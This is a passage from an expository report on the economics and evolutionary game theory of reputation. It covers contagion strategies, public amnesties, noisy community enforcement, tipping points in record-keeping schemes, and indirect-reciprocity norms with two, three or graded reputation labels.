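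Xiao and van der Schaar stress that this differs from a lottery with fixed odds. Such a lottery ignores what has already happened, so the number of punishments grows in proportion to the number of false reports. If the platform keeps track of past punishments, it can use the same refusals to deter defection in many periods. Similarly, Rubinstein's court judges an offence against the driver's whole record. In both cases, very little actual punishment is enough to deter very patient people.

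Both sides of the market also have to be long-lived. In Dellarocas's model, only the seller is long-lived, and the loss from false reports remains even if buyers use the full history.

### The price of using history

The platform only has to solve two linear equations each period, but it needs to know b, c, δ and the error rate, and it must count how many users have each rating. Its estimate of the error rate doesn't have to be exact. In Xiao and van der Schaar's simulations, an estimate that was wrong by less than 50% changed welfare by less than 5%, although the effect was larger when reports were less reliable.

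Coordination is harder than under GrimK, because all users have to hear the current plan and switch to it at the same time. Refusing someone with a low rating was correct in period 3 but a violation in period 5, so a user who missed the announcement could lose their own high rating. Under GrimK, the rule never changes, and players need to know only their own record and their partner's.

In the model, the same users also stay on the platform forever, they all have the same b and c, and they report honestly, though sometimes wrongly. If users lied on purpose, the platform would itself have to assess the quality of help.

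The hardest requirement to meet is probably that users be patient. Suppose the platform can lose at most 5% of the maximum welfare, with b = 3, c = 1 and a 10% error rate. By Xiao and van der Schaar's formulas, δ must be at least 0.985 for five users and 0.9998 for a thousand, even with the most favourable update rule. In the larger community, users would have to value a benefit 3,000 periods away more than half as much as the same benefit today.

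The two-level version of Rule A needs a δ of only 0.42 for the same b, c and error rate. In a large community where nobody leaves, it reaches 90% of maximum welfare, so using history could add at most the remaining 10%, and only if members were patient enough.

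## Can cooperation recover after many reputations have been spoiled?

Cooperation can recover if people can regain good standing no matter how many others have lost theirs. Zhang and colleagues' full-reset schemes allow this, so a community that follows the rule returns to its usual mix of levels within L + 1 periods, even if everyone starts at level 0. In other schemes, people can keep or repair a good record only by meeting others who have one. Bad records then spread to people who did nothing wrong, and the community may never clear them.

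### How defection spreads without records

The spread of defection is easiest to see in a community with no records. Kandori studies this case in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, alongside the label scheme. Members see only what happens in their own meetings and can't recognise their partners. Each member cooperates until a partner defects, then defects on everyone forever.

Under contagion, someone who defects gains g once, but the partner then starts defecting on others, who do the same. In a community of 1,000, the number of defectors roughly doubles each period at first. It reaches about 640 after ten periods and nearly everyone after thirteen, including the people the first defector meets. If members are patient enough, fear of this outcome keeps anyone from defecting first.

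*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains that it is harder to make people pass the defection on. Suppose Ana sees the first defection. She can infer that almost everyone else is still cooperating, and that she would slow the spread by continuing to cooperate. She may therefore prefer to ignore what she saw, but if everyone did that, the threat would not be credible. Kandori solves this by assuming that the loss from cooperating with a defector, l, is large enough that Ana defects to protect herself. The required l grows with the size of the community and becomes implausibly large in big ones.

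Under contagion, a single accidental defection eventually ends all cooperation, and nothing in the strategy brings it back. Kandori acknowledged that a little noise "causes complete breakdown of cooperation in the community" and suggested that this may be why such norms are rare.

### A public amnesty

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, argues that an occasional amnesty can make contagion less fragile. At the end of each period, everyone sees the same random number between 0 and 1. If it is at or above a cut-off q, all members go back to cooperating, whatever they have seen. If it is below q, those who have met a defection defect in the next period. Kandori's version is the case q = 1, in which there is never an amnesty.

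A lower cut-off makes punishment shorter, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. But it makes Ana more willing to pass a defection on, because her only reason to hold back is to slow the contagion, and that matters less if an amnesty will soon end it.

Ellison shows that one cut-off can satisfy both requirements. q is set so that a member of a fully cooperative community is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once somebody else is spreading defection, one more defector does less damage, because many of the people they would infect will be infected anyway. Defecting therefore leads to a smaller future loss, so Ana strictly prefers it.

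The damage depends on q and δ only through their product. Suppose permanent contagion would just deter defection at δ = 0.9. In this scheme, a community with more patient members can forgive sooner, because it needs a cut-off q of only 0.9/δ. A defection then leads to an average of 18 periods of punishment at δ = 0.95 and 10 at δ = 0.99.

The amnesty also makes cooperation robust to trembles (independent accidental defections), but only if they are very rare. If each of 1,000 members defects by accident once in a million periods, the community has one accident every 1,000 periods. With an average punishment of ten periods, contagion is under way about 1% of the time. If each member defects by accident once in 10,000 periods, contagion is under way about half the time.

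Ellison also shows that patient members don't need the shared random number if they split time into separate sequences of periods, as in Clark and colleagues' threading. But without amnesties, trembles eventually end cooperation in every sequence. Pei notes that average payoffs can still be close to those from full cooperation if trembles are rare enough.

Contagion works less well in trade than in the prisoner's dilemma, where an infected member gains something by defecting. A buyer who has been cheated once probably believes that the other sellers are still honest, and so would lose by refusing to buy from them. Pei describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz in which buyers delay the punishment. By the time they stop buying, they expect so many sellers to be cheating that they have nothing to gain by continuing.

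### Members who never cooperate

An amnesty gives everyone a fresh start, but it helps only if people then cooperate. Ellison pointed out that a single member who always defected would undermine the contagion strategy, because defection would start again after each amnesty. Members who have met many defections may also conclude that many others in the community always defect, and then have no reason to cooperate after an amnesty.

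In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove that no other strategy solves this problem in a large anonymous community if the number of permanent defectors is uncertain. Their earlier version, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), gives an upper limit on the remaining members' payoff. If one person in 10,000 always defects in a community of a million, and g and l are both 1, the others' average payoff is at most about 8% of what full cooperation would bring, however patient they are.

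Any member can behave like a permanent defector. Deterring this requires cooperation to fall noticeably with each additional defector. But if the number of permanent defectors could be anywhere from, say, 90 to 110, cooperation can't fall noticeably at every step and still be high for most of that range.

One response is to deal in smaller groups. If 1% of people always defect and one of them is enough to ruin a group, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no permanent defectors, while a group of 1,000 has almost no chance. If gains from trade grow in proportion to group size, the best size is about 100, or in general roughly one divided by the share of permanent defectors.

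Players can also tell each other who defected. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's schemes, partners recognise each other and share blacklists before they act, so they can punish only the defectors. In large communities, this allows cooperation among much less patient players. But the blacklists are a kind of shared record, which contagion was supposed to replace.

### Contagion with records and frequent failures

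Contagion can occur even when members have good records. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024), each person's record shows whether their past meetings succeeded or failed, but not who caused a failure. A meeting succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and never succeeds otherwise. So if p is 0.9, one in ten meetings between cooperating partners fails through bad luck.

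They divide members into cooperators and defectors:

- Newcomers start as cooperators and remain so after every success.
- After a failure, a cooperator becomes a defector with probability φ. A random draw, which goes on the record with the outcome, decides this separately for each meeting.
- Defectors never become cooperators again.
- Two cooperators cooperate with each other. In every other meeting, both partners defect.

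The last rule makes defection contagious. When a cooperator meets a defector, the meeting is certain to fail, so the cooperator may become a defector too. Fudenberg and Wolitzky suggest interpreting the random draw as whether a failure turns into a dispute that people remember.

As in the lending club, φ should be as low as deterrence allows. Defecting on a cooperator gains g and raises the chance of failure by p, from 1 − p to certainty. Each failure must therefore reduce the member's expected future payoff by at least g/p. Members discount the future only because they may leave, so δ is the chance of staying. If μ is the share of cooperators, the incentive constraint just binds at

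φ = (1 − δ)g / (δpμ²)

With p = 0.9, g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, this is 0.089, so about one failure in eleven turns a cooperator into a defector. At δ = 0.99 it is about one in 124.

### Welfare in a community and in a partnership

How much does all this punishment reduce welfare? Two people who always deal with each other can use the same strategy, switching to permanent defection with some probability after a failure. While they cooperate, their meetings fail with probability 1 − p, and each failure lowers each partner's expected payoff by g/p. Welfare in a fixed partnership is therefore

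1 − (1 − p)g/p

or zero if this is negative. In a community, a cooperator earns 1 only when the partner is also a cooperator, which happens with probability μ. Meetings fail with probability 1 − pμ. A cooperator's average payoff is therefore μ − (1 − pμ)g/p.

Welfare is also μ², the share of meetings between two cooperators. The two expressions must be equal, because newcomers start as cooperators and can expect the average payoff over their lives. The larger solution is

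μ = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p]

If p is less than 4g/(1 + g)², the equation has no solution and the community can't cooperate at all. These formulas give the following welfare, where 1 is full cooperation. In the avoidance rows, members can refuse a meeting.

| Chance of success, p | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community, g = 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Community with avoidance, g = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
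| Partnership, g = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Community, g = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Community with avoidance, g = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Partnership, g = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The chance of staying, δ, doesn't appear in the welfare formulas. People who stay longer need a smaller φ to deter them, but they also go through more failures, and the two effects cancel out. A higher δ therefore doesn't reduce the loss, as long as δ is high enough for the scheme to work at all. At p = 0.9 and g = 0.5, δ must be at least 0.44.

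### Why noise hurts communities more

In a partnership, people switch to defection only after a failure of their own, but in a community they also suffer from failures that happened to strangers. With p = 0.9 and g = 0.5, 83% of members are cooperators. A cooperator's meetings fail 8% of the time through bad luck and 17% of the time because the partner is a defector, so two thirds of the failures on a cooperator's record come from contagion. At g = 0.2, less than a quarter do.

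Contagion also makes good standing less valuable, because fewer partners will cooperate. The community has to compensate by punishing more failures, which creates more defectors. If p falls from 0.90 to 0.89 at g = 0.5, community welfare falls from 0.69 to 0.60, while partnership welfare falls by less than 0.01.

At p = 8/9, community welfare is 0.56, and three quarters of members are still cooperators. If p falls any further, no amount of punishment makes cooperation worthwhile, and welfare drops straight to 0. Welfare in a partnership would still be 0.94. For g above 1, a community of this kind can't cooperate, no matter how small the chance of bad luck is.

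Communities usually have advantages that the formulas leave out, such as a wider choice of specialists. To match a partnership at p = 0.9, a community would need to be about 4% more productive if g is 0.2, but 36% more productive if g is 0.5. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are best suited to low-stakes dealings. Their conclusion assumes that people are relatively more tempted to cheat when the stakes are high. Economists commonly assume this, but Fudenberg and Wolitzky know of no direct evidence for it.

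### Could two defectors simply make up?

These limits apply only to coordination-proof equilibria. In these, two people who meet never settle for an outcome if both would do better under another that neither would want to depart from. Outcomes that fail this test are fragile, because partners who could talk briefly would abandon them.

Without this restriction, a community can sometimes do as well as a partnership. Suppose cooperators also cooperate with defectors, and both players defect only when two defectors meet. A success can turn a defector back into a cooperator. Then nobody loses a successful meeting just because their partner has a bad record, so the contagion disappears. Fudenberg and Wolitzky find that this strategy reaches partnership welfare if g is small enough and members stay long enough.

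The difficulty arises when two defectors meet. Both would be better off cooperating, since each would get 1 instead of 0 and might regain good standing. But the scheme depends on their not doing so. If defectors cooperated with each other too, they would never be punished, and nobody would have a reason to avoid becoming one.

A more plausible remedy is to let members avoid a partner, which also helped with first-order records. If either person can refuse a meeting, and refusing gives both a payoff of 0 and adds no failure to their records, cooperators become defectors only after failures in meetings where both people cooperated.

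With p = 0.9 and g = 0.5, avoidance raises the share of cooperators from 83% to 94% and welfare from 0.69 to 0.89. It helps more at p = 0.85, where welfare rises from 0 to 0.83. Welfare remains below the partnership level because a cooperator still loses a period whenever the partner turns out to be a defector.

### Starting with nothing but bad records

Defectors in this model never recover, so cooperation can recover only through newcomers. Suppose everyone's record is bad, δ is 0.9, and all newcomers follow the strategy for p = 0.9 and g = 0.5. Fudenberg and Wolitzky's formula then gives a share of cooperators of 54% after ten periods and 70% after twenty. The share gradually approaches the usual 83%.

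But self-interested newcomers would probably not follow the strategy. The community chose φ so that a good record is just valuable enough to deter defection when 83% of members are cooperators. When only 10% are, a good record is worth much less, and newcomers gain by defecting on one another. To survive such a shock, a community would need to punish more failures than the formula requires, which would lower welfare in normal times.

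### Tipping points in simple records

Under GrimK, the lifelong threshold scheme, a community can fail to recover even if everyone follows the strategy. In the earlier example from Clark and colleagues, with 80% survival and 2% recording errors, a threshold of K = 1 causes the share of players with good records to settle at only 25%, whatever it was at the start. With K = 2, the share has three steady states, at 99%, 92% and 65%.

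Under GrimK, justified defections also add marks, so bad records lead to more bad records and the community can have several steady states. Clark and colleagues prove that a better distribution of records today always leads to a better one tomorrow. The community ends up in the best steady state if everyone starts with a clean record, and in the worst steady state if everyone starts with a bad one.

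The middle steady state is unstable. A community close to it moves towards one of the others, so a moderate shock can have a permanent effect. The following outcomes come from iterating Clark and colleagues' equations for K = 2:

| Starting point | Good records at the start | Good records in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a clean record | 100% | 99% |
| Best steady state, after 8% of good records turn bad | 91% | 99% |
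| Best steady state, after 10% of good records turn bad | 89% | 65% |
| Everyone has a bad record | 0% | 65% |
| Worst steady state, after an amnesty for 70% of bad records | 89% | 65% |
| Worst steady state, after an amnesty for 80% of bad records | 93% | 99% |

One bad batch of reports can therefore move the community from the best steady state to the worst. The share of meetings with mutual cooperation would fall from 97% to 42%, even though the error rate would not have changed. To undo the damage, the community would have to clear more than 70% of the bad records. A smaller amnesty would have only a temporary effect.

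Recovery depends both on how many players have good records and on how many of those records are completely clean. Players with one mark are still in good standing, but another mark would cost them that standing. After the 8% shock, slightly fewer than 92% of players have good records, but most of those records are completely clean, so the community recovers.

Members have no reason to leave the worst steady state by themselves. For example, if g is 0.3 and l is 4, following GrimK is in each player's interest in all three steady states.

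### When one bad member stops a whole group

Recovery can be even harder when people cooperate in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* considers groups of three strangers, each of whom can pay 1 into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by R and divided equally among all three. With R = 2, each person gets back only two thirds of their own contribution, but if all three contribute, each makes a net gain of 1.

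Everyone has a public label, good or bad, and a behaviour rule can depend on a person's own label and on how many of the other two people have good labels. The paper tests all 262,144 combinations of a behaviour rule and a norm for updating labels. With R = 2 and error rates of 2%, 656 combinations sustain some cooperation and can keep out people who follow a different behaviour rule. At R = 1.1, where the gains from cooperating are small, only 128 of them still do both, and each achieves more than 90% of the best possible payoff.

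These 128 combinations follow a principle the paper summarises as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Everyone contributes when the other two are good. If exactly one of the others is bad, a good person contributes nothing and keeps their good label.

When a community is cooperating well, a free rider is almost always the only bad member of a group. If people kept cooperating until both of their partners were bad, the free rider would nearly always go unpunished. This is the reason to stop cooperating with the whole group because of one person, though it may seem harsh. People rarely meet two bad partners at once, so their response in that case hardly matters for stability, and the successful combinations differ on it.

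But it matters a great deal once bad labels are common. Twelve of the 128 combinations are bistable, meaning the community can settle into either a cooperative state or one in which nearly everyone has a bad label. In some of them, a person with a bad label can regain a good one only by contributing when both partners are good. If 10% of people are good, both partners are good only one time in a hundred.

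Under one such norm, good people keep their label when they refuse a group with any bad member. Suppose 5% of the labels that should be good are mistakenly assigned as bad, and 0.01% of those that should be bad are assigned as good. According to the paper's equations, the share of good labels settles at 94% if it starts above about 5%, and falls to 0.2% if it starts lower.

This produces hysteresis, in which removing the cause of a collapse doesn't restore cooperation. Suppose people increasingly fail to contribute when they mean to, perhaps because they lack the money. Under this norm, the cooperative state survives until about 54% of intended contributions fail. By the time people can afford to contribute again, almost everyone has a bad label, and cooperation doesn't return even if the failure rate falls to zero.

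### What allows a group to recover

The most direct remedy is to let people with bad labels earn good ones even when few others have them. Most of the 128 combinations do this and always return to the cooperative state, so a community can avoid the trap and still punish free riders strictly.

Fewer false accusations also help, and more surprisingly, so do some undeserved good labels. These labels make free riders harder to identify, but when nearly everyone has a bad label, they create the first few people with good labels, with whom others can restore their own. In the case the paper examines most closely, the trap disappears if false bad labels are no more than about 20 times as common as false good ones. The danger is greatest when false bad labels are common and false good ones are very rare.

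The paper contrasts this with two-person models, where reputations recover from any starting point. That is true of the usual models with two labels and a norm that excuses justified defections, but not of GrimK, which is also a two-person scheme.

### Do small communities drift between good and bad states?

The models of tipping points assume a population so large that chance events average out. In a small community, chance alone can push cooperation past the tipping point. Under GrimK with K = 2, a loss of 10% of the good records is enough, which is two people in a group of 20. In a community of 20,000, about 2,000 people would have to lose their good records at nearly the same time, and independent errors would practically never cause that.

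A small group can also return to the good state by chance. In the worst steady state, about seven of the 20 people have bad records, and newcomers may happen to replace most of them within a few periods. So small groups drift between good and bad states, while a large community may stay in a bad state so long that its members can't expect to see it end.

As long as errors are possible, a small group never settles permanently, but it can spend much more time in some states than in others. A state is stochastically stable if the group still spends a substantial share of its time there as random mistakes become extremely rare. This usually depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave each state. If two mistakes are enough to leave a state but it takes ten to return, the group will rarely be in that state in the long run.

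*Evolution and Information in a Gift-Giving Game* (Johnson, Levine and Pesendorfer, 2001) applies this test to strangers who can look up each other's past behaviour and who learn which strategies work. In the long run, people exchange gifts if a gift is worth more than four times what the giver gives up, but not if it is worth less than twice that amount.

This is a stricter requirement than the incentive constraint. With correct reports, labels can sustain a favour that costs 1 and is worth 1.5 if δ is at least two thirds. Such a community could cooperate for a long time, but random mistakes would eventually end the cooperation, and the community would spend most of its time not cooperating. A favour worth 10, as in most of the examples so far, easily meets the requirement.

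## What do evolutionary models with graded reputations find?

In evolutionary models, a third label or a longer scale of scores helps mainly because people can then overlook a single bad report. This makes some norms work that fail when the only labels are good and bad. But it also gives people room to cheat without losing help. Under most of the stable norms in these models, someone with an undeserved bad label can clear it by helping once.

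### How evolutionary models test a norm

In the models discussed so far, people work out whether defecting would benefit them. In evolutionary models, each person instead follows a fixed strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs spread because others copy them.

A norm in this literature combines a rule for behaviour with a rule for updating labels. To test a norm, researchers assume that nearly everyone follows it, then add a few "mutants" who behave differently. The norm is evolutionarily stable if every mutant earns less than those who follow it.

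Most of these models use the gift-giving game under the name "donation game". Each round pairs one random donor with one random recipient, so people are donors about half the time. They play so many rounds that only their average payoff matters. The models have no discount factor, and the condition for cooperation depends mainly on b/c, the benefit of a favour divided by its cost.

Other studies simulate the copying itself. In Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, one person at a time compares payoffs with a random role model and copies that person's norm with probability

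1 / (1 + e^(−s × difference))

With s = 1, the probability is 73% if the role model earns 1 more and 27% if the role model earns 1 less. Worse strategies therefore sometimes spread by luck. The result of a simulation is the share of time the population spends with each norm.

A norm can pass either test and still be vulnerable to a strategy that nobody included in the model. The incentive constraint in earlier sections is more demanding because it covers anything a self-interested person might do.

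### Image scoring

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced image scoring in 1998. Each player in their model has a score between −5 and +5, which rises by one when they help and falls by one when they refuse. Donors help anyone whose score is high enough.

These scores are first-order records, so donors lose a point even for refusing to help a cheat and would do better to help. Most theorists therefore concluded that image scoring can't sustain cooperation. But Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2018) point out in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations* that laboratory experiments suggest people use image scoring to judge each other.

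The usual remedy is standing. People lose their good standing if they refuse to help someone in good standing, but not if they refuse to help someone who isn't.

### How an excused refusal stops an error

Suppose everyone has a good label until a false report gives Ana a bad one. She can clear it by helping someone with a good label. But she is as likely to be the recipient as the donor in each round she plays, so on average one person refuses her before she gets the chance to help.

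Say that person is Boris. Under image scoring with two labels, Boris now has a bad label too, and on average one person will refuse him before he can clear it. Whoever refuses him also gets a bad label, and the process repeats, so the expected number of refusals from a single error has no limit in a large population.

Under the standing rule, Boris keeps his good label when he refuses to help Ana, because her label is bad. The error leads to one refusal on average and ends when Ana next helps someone.

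The update rule can also excuse only a share q of justified refusals. According to the formula in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023), one wrong label then leads to an average of 1/q refusals, which is two when q is one half and ten when q is one tenth.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all 4,096 combinations of 16 behaviour rules and 256 update rules for two public labels. They found eight norms that sustain cooperation and resist every other behaviour rule. These "leading eight" have four things in common:

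- Good people help each other and stay good.
- Anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad.
- Good people refuse bad people and stay good.
- Bad people help good people and immediately become good.

The leading eight, numbered L1 to L8, differ only in how people with bad labels should treat each other and in how observers judge dealings with them. L3 is Simple Standing and L6 is Stern Judging. When errors are rare, all eight are stable whenever b is greater than c. The same condition applies to a single period of unpaid help when members are perfectly patient.

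### What faster forgiveness costs

Murase and Hilbe looked for norms that clear wrong labels faster than the leading eight. The ones they found work only if favours are worth more. They also found the "secondary sixteen", a group of norms under which people labelled bad don't have to help anyone to regain a good label.

| How a bad label clears | Benefit must exceed | Refusals caused by one wrong label |
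|---|---|---|
| The person helps someone good (leading eight) | c | 1 |
| The person helps someone good, or someone good refuses them | 2c | ½ |
| The person's next turn as donor comes, and they refuse (secondary sixteen) | 2c | 2 |

In the middle row, Ana's bad label lasts only until her next round. Half the time she is the donor in that round, so she clears the label before anyone can refuse her. But a real defector also has a 50% chance of losing nothing, so the expected loss from defecting is b/2, which exceeds c only if b > 2c.

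Under the secondary sixteen, a defector saves c now and another c on the next turn as donor, and loses b once on average, so b again has to be greater than 2c. For very patient members, this is equivalent to the one-period exclusion from the section on correct reports. A wrong label leads to two refusals because one person refuses Ana on average and the behaviour rule requires her to refuse one person.

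Exclusion can also last longer. Suppose each turn as donor restores a good label only with probability p. Murase and Hilbe's formulas then give:

| Chance of forgiveness per turn, p | 1 | ½ | 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns before forgiveness | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Benefit must exceed | 2c | 1.5c | 1.1c |
| Refusals caused by one wrong label | 2 | 4 | 20 |

Longer exclusion can sustain less valuable favours, but each error does more damage. At an error rate of 0.1%, wrong labels would prevent about 2% of favours in the last column.

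If bad people have to help in order to recover, slower recovery is useful only when some defectors escape a bad label. Suppose the update rule overlooks 30% of refusals between good people. If one act of help always restores a good label, b must be at least 1.43 times c to deter defection. If it restores the label only 70% of the time, any b above c is enough, but a wrong label then leads to an average of 1.43 refusals instead of one.

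### A third label can make image scoring work

Tanabe and colleagues add a neutral label between good and bad. Under their version of image scoring, helping moves a person up one label and refusing moves them down one. Donors who mean to help fail to do so 2% of the time, and donors are assessed wrongly 2% of the time.

With two labels, image scoring usually fails. With three, they find stable populations with more than 94% cooperation whenever b/c is above 1.94. Most people in them are lenient, meaning that they help anyone good or neutral and refuse only bad people. The exact mix depends on b/c:

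- Between 1.94 and 8.23, a minority of stricter people refuse those with neutral labels.
- Between 8.23 and 12.53, everyone is lenient.
- Above 12.53, some people help everyone.

The neutral label protects people who punish. A donor who refuses to help a bad person drops to neutral, but lenient people still help him. The next time he can help someone, he will probably meet a good person, help them, and return to good. Someone who keeps defecting falls further, to bad.

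Strict people are necessary because a first refusal would otherwise lead to no loss. Someone who refuses a neutral person saves c and becomes neutral, then loses b if the next potential helper is strict. If a share c/b of people are strict, the average loss is c, which equals the saving. The share of strict people approaches c/b as errors become very rare. With b = 10 and c = 1, one strict person in ten is enough.

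This share works like the punishment probability φ in the lending club. Murase and Hilbe find the same number for generous scoring, a two-label variant of image scoring in which a refusal leads to a bad label only with probability c/b. But donors are then indifferent between helping and refusing, so the norm doesn't meet the strict definition of evolutionary stability.

### How selfish people can use the neutral label

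A strategy called Self exploits this tolerance. Self players refuse to help when their own reputation is good and help when it isn't. Among lenient players, without errors, they alternate between good and neutral and always receive help. With b = 10 and c = 1, a Self player spends 0.5 on helping others for every 10 it receives, while everyone else spends 1.

Tanabe and colleagues prevent this by sometimes making reputation drop further after a refusal. If a good person who refuses to help has a 50% chance of dropping straight to bad, Self players spend a fifth of their time with a bad label. Overall, they help 60% of the time and receive help 80% of the time. Ignoring errors, this gives them a lower payoff than full cooperation if b is more than twice c.

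The steeper fall also punishes people who refused by mistake. When everyone is lenient, it lowers the cooperation rate from 98% to 93%. Letting bad people jump straight back to good doesn't have this disadvantage, but it doesn't stop Self players either. So in this model, deterring selfish people depends on how far their reputation falls rather than how slowly it recovers.

A third label can also trap a population at low cooperation. In one of Tanabe and colleagues' norms, anyone who deals with a bad person gets a negative assessment, whatever they do. Under this norm, one mixed population can settle at more than 93% cooperation or less than 3%, depending on where it starts, much like the groups in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*.

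### Recovery usually takes one step

Tanabe and colleagues considered 512 combinations of rules. In *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, Murase, Kim and Baek (2021) used a supercomputer to check about 33 billion. Their rules can depend on the donor's label as well as the recipient's, and neutral need not be better than bad. They kept the norms that, with error rates of 0.1%, reach at least 99% cooperation and resist every other behaviour rule at all tested values of b/c from 1.1 to 10.

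Of the roughly 2.07 million norms that passed, 66% allow a bad person to return to good standing in one step by helping someone. Under the other 34%, recovery takes more than one step on average, usually from bad to neutral and then to good.

Some norms require help only in the first step of recovery. A bad person helps once to become neutral, then has to refuse to help a good person to become good. One act of help is enough to cancel the gain from one defection, so the second step adds nothing to deterrence, and it slightly increases the damage from errors. In Murase and colleagues' examples, cooperation is 99.80% under a norm with one-step recovery and 99.45% under one with two steps.

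They also found that the update rule doesn't have to fully excuse justified refusals. In 28% of the successful norms, at least some people who correctly refuse a bad person lose their good label. Suppose Boris refuses Ana, who is bad, and becomes neutral. Carla may then refuse Boris, but she keeps her good label, so the chain of refusals ends. With only two labels, the only way to penalise Boris would be to call him bad, and the chain would continue.

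The number of norms is weak evidence about which ones real communities would use. Many of the two million differ only in rare situations, such as a meeting between two bad people. A community can also always add a label and ignore it, as Proposition 2 implies for full-reset schemes. In the most common type of norm in the search, the third label plays almost no role.

### Should helping a bad person count as good?

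The leading eight norms differ in how they judge a good person who helps a bad one. The helper stays good under L1, L3, L4 and L7 but becomes bad under L2, L5, L6 and L8. Whether the stricter judgement is an advantage depends on whether everyone sees the same labels.

When labels are public, a norm is more stable if it counts helping bad people as bad. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) tested 1,048,576 combinations of rules in three kinds of game: prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games (where it is best to cooperate with a defector) and stag hunts (where it is best to do whatever the partner does). If helping bad people counts as good, people who help everyone have labels as good as anyone's. In stag hunts, they can then earn more than people who follow the established norm, and spread.

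Among the leading eight, only L2 is stable in all three kinds of game when errors are very rare. Under L2, people are good if and only if they follow the behaviour rule. The rule requires bad people to cooperate with everyone, including each other.

This last instruction lets two people with bad labels recover at once. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, if both cooperate, each gets 1, becomes good, and gets 1 again in the next round. If one defects instead, that person gets 1 + g now and −l in the next round, while making amends. Defecting gives a lower total if 1 + g − l < 2, which is the condition g < 1 + l assumed from the start of this report.

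When people form their own opinions, the stricter judgement lets disagreements spread. Suppose Carla wrongly thinks that Dan is bad, and she sees Ana help him. Under L2, she now thinks that Ana is bad too. Under L1, she thinks no worse of Ana, so the disagreement doesn't spread this way.

*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) studied this problem with reputations and amounts of help that can take any value from 0 to 1. It calculated what happens when a few opinions fall slightly below 1. Opinions return to 1 slowly under L1, L3, L4 and L7, and don't return under the other four.

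A community can recover faster if people react a little less strongly. Let A be how much a donor's reputation falls for each unit of help withheld, and B how much people reduce their help for each unit of reputation lost. If nothing else affects opinions or help, then small disagreements disappear quickly when AB is less than 1. But to resist slightly less cooperative norms, the community needs

b/c > 1/(AB)

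In Simple Standing, A and B are both 1. If both are 0.9, AB is 0.81 and b must be at least 1.23 times c. When people update 40% of their opinions in each step, the average error then halves in about nine steps. If AB is 0.5, the error halves in about three steps, but b must be at least twice c. So here too, a community can recover from errors faster only if favours are more valuable.

These results cover only small errors and norms that differ slightly from the existing one. They don't show that the community could resist people who never help.

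### Which norms do finer scores rescue?

Schmid and colleagues tested the leading eight against such people. In their simulations, 50 people keep private scores for each other from −5 to +5. Each person sees 90% of interactions and misreads 5% of those. A good assessment adds one point to a score and a bad one subtracts one. When deciding whom to help, people treat anyone with a score of 0 or more as good. A favour adds 5 to the recipient's payoff and takes 1 from the helper's. Each norm competes with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection.

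With only two labels, L2 is the only one of the eight norms that does well. L8 does particularly badly because it splits the population into many hostile groups, as Le and Baek describe. With the longer scale, the population follows L1, L2 or L7 more than 80% of the time when that norm is available, and L8 almost 70% of the time. L3 to L6 still lose to unconditional defection.

Cooperation reaches almost 90% under L1, L2 and L7. It stays above 80% even when people misread 10% of what they see, and L8 still produces cooperation more than half the time.

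Two features of the norms explain most of these results:

| Norms | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | Small disagreements in the continuous model | Integer scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L7 | stays good | stays bad | disappear slowly | succeed |
| L2, L8 | becomes bad | stays bad | persist | succeed |
| L3, L4 | stays good | becomes good | disappear slowly | fail |
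| L5, L6 | becomes bad | becomes good | persist | fail |

L3 to L6 fail because defectors can improve their reputations without helping anyone. When most people are defectors with bad labels, they constantly refuse to help each other. Observers using these norms count such refusals as good, so they come to trust some of the defectors and help them. A longer scale reduces the effect of misreadings, but this problem comes from the norms themselves.

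The longer scale solves the problem that L2 and L8 have in the continuous model, probably because people help fully as long as a score is at least 0. If Carla gives Ana a 4 and Boris gives her a 5, both still treat her as good. In the continuous model, Carla would help her slightly less, and others would react to that.

After a single disagreement, a group of 50 returns to agreement in about 50 interactions under L1, L3, L4 and L7, and in about 65 under the other four. In large groups, this usually happens before anyone has refused to help. With only two labels, recovery is less certain and can take much longer as the group grows.

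### Why the longest scale isn't the best

An intermediate number of levels leads to the most cooperation under all four successful norms. On the scale from −5 to +5, a person at the top can lose five points and still count as good. This protects cooperators from misreadings, but if a person at the top starts defecting, others keep helping them until the sixth bad assessment. A person at the bottom needs five good assessments to count as good again.

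Adding levels doesn't always help when there are few of them, either. Going from two levels to three reduces the share of time the population follows L2 from 89% to 46%. The extra level makes defectors harder to identify, and L2 gains less from it because L2 already does well with two.

The simulations probably make long scales look safer than they are. They include people who always help and people who never do, but nobody like Self. Someone who refused when their score was safely above 0 and helped when it got close to 0 could keep getting help while giving it only about half the time. Tanabe and colleagues found that this strategy undermines three-label image scoring unless a refusal can lead straight to a bad label. On the longer scale, a refusal never takes away more than one point.

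### Can private generosity replace a longer scale?

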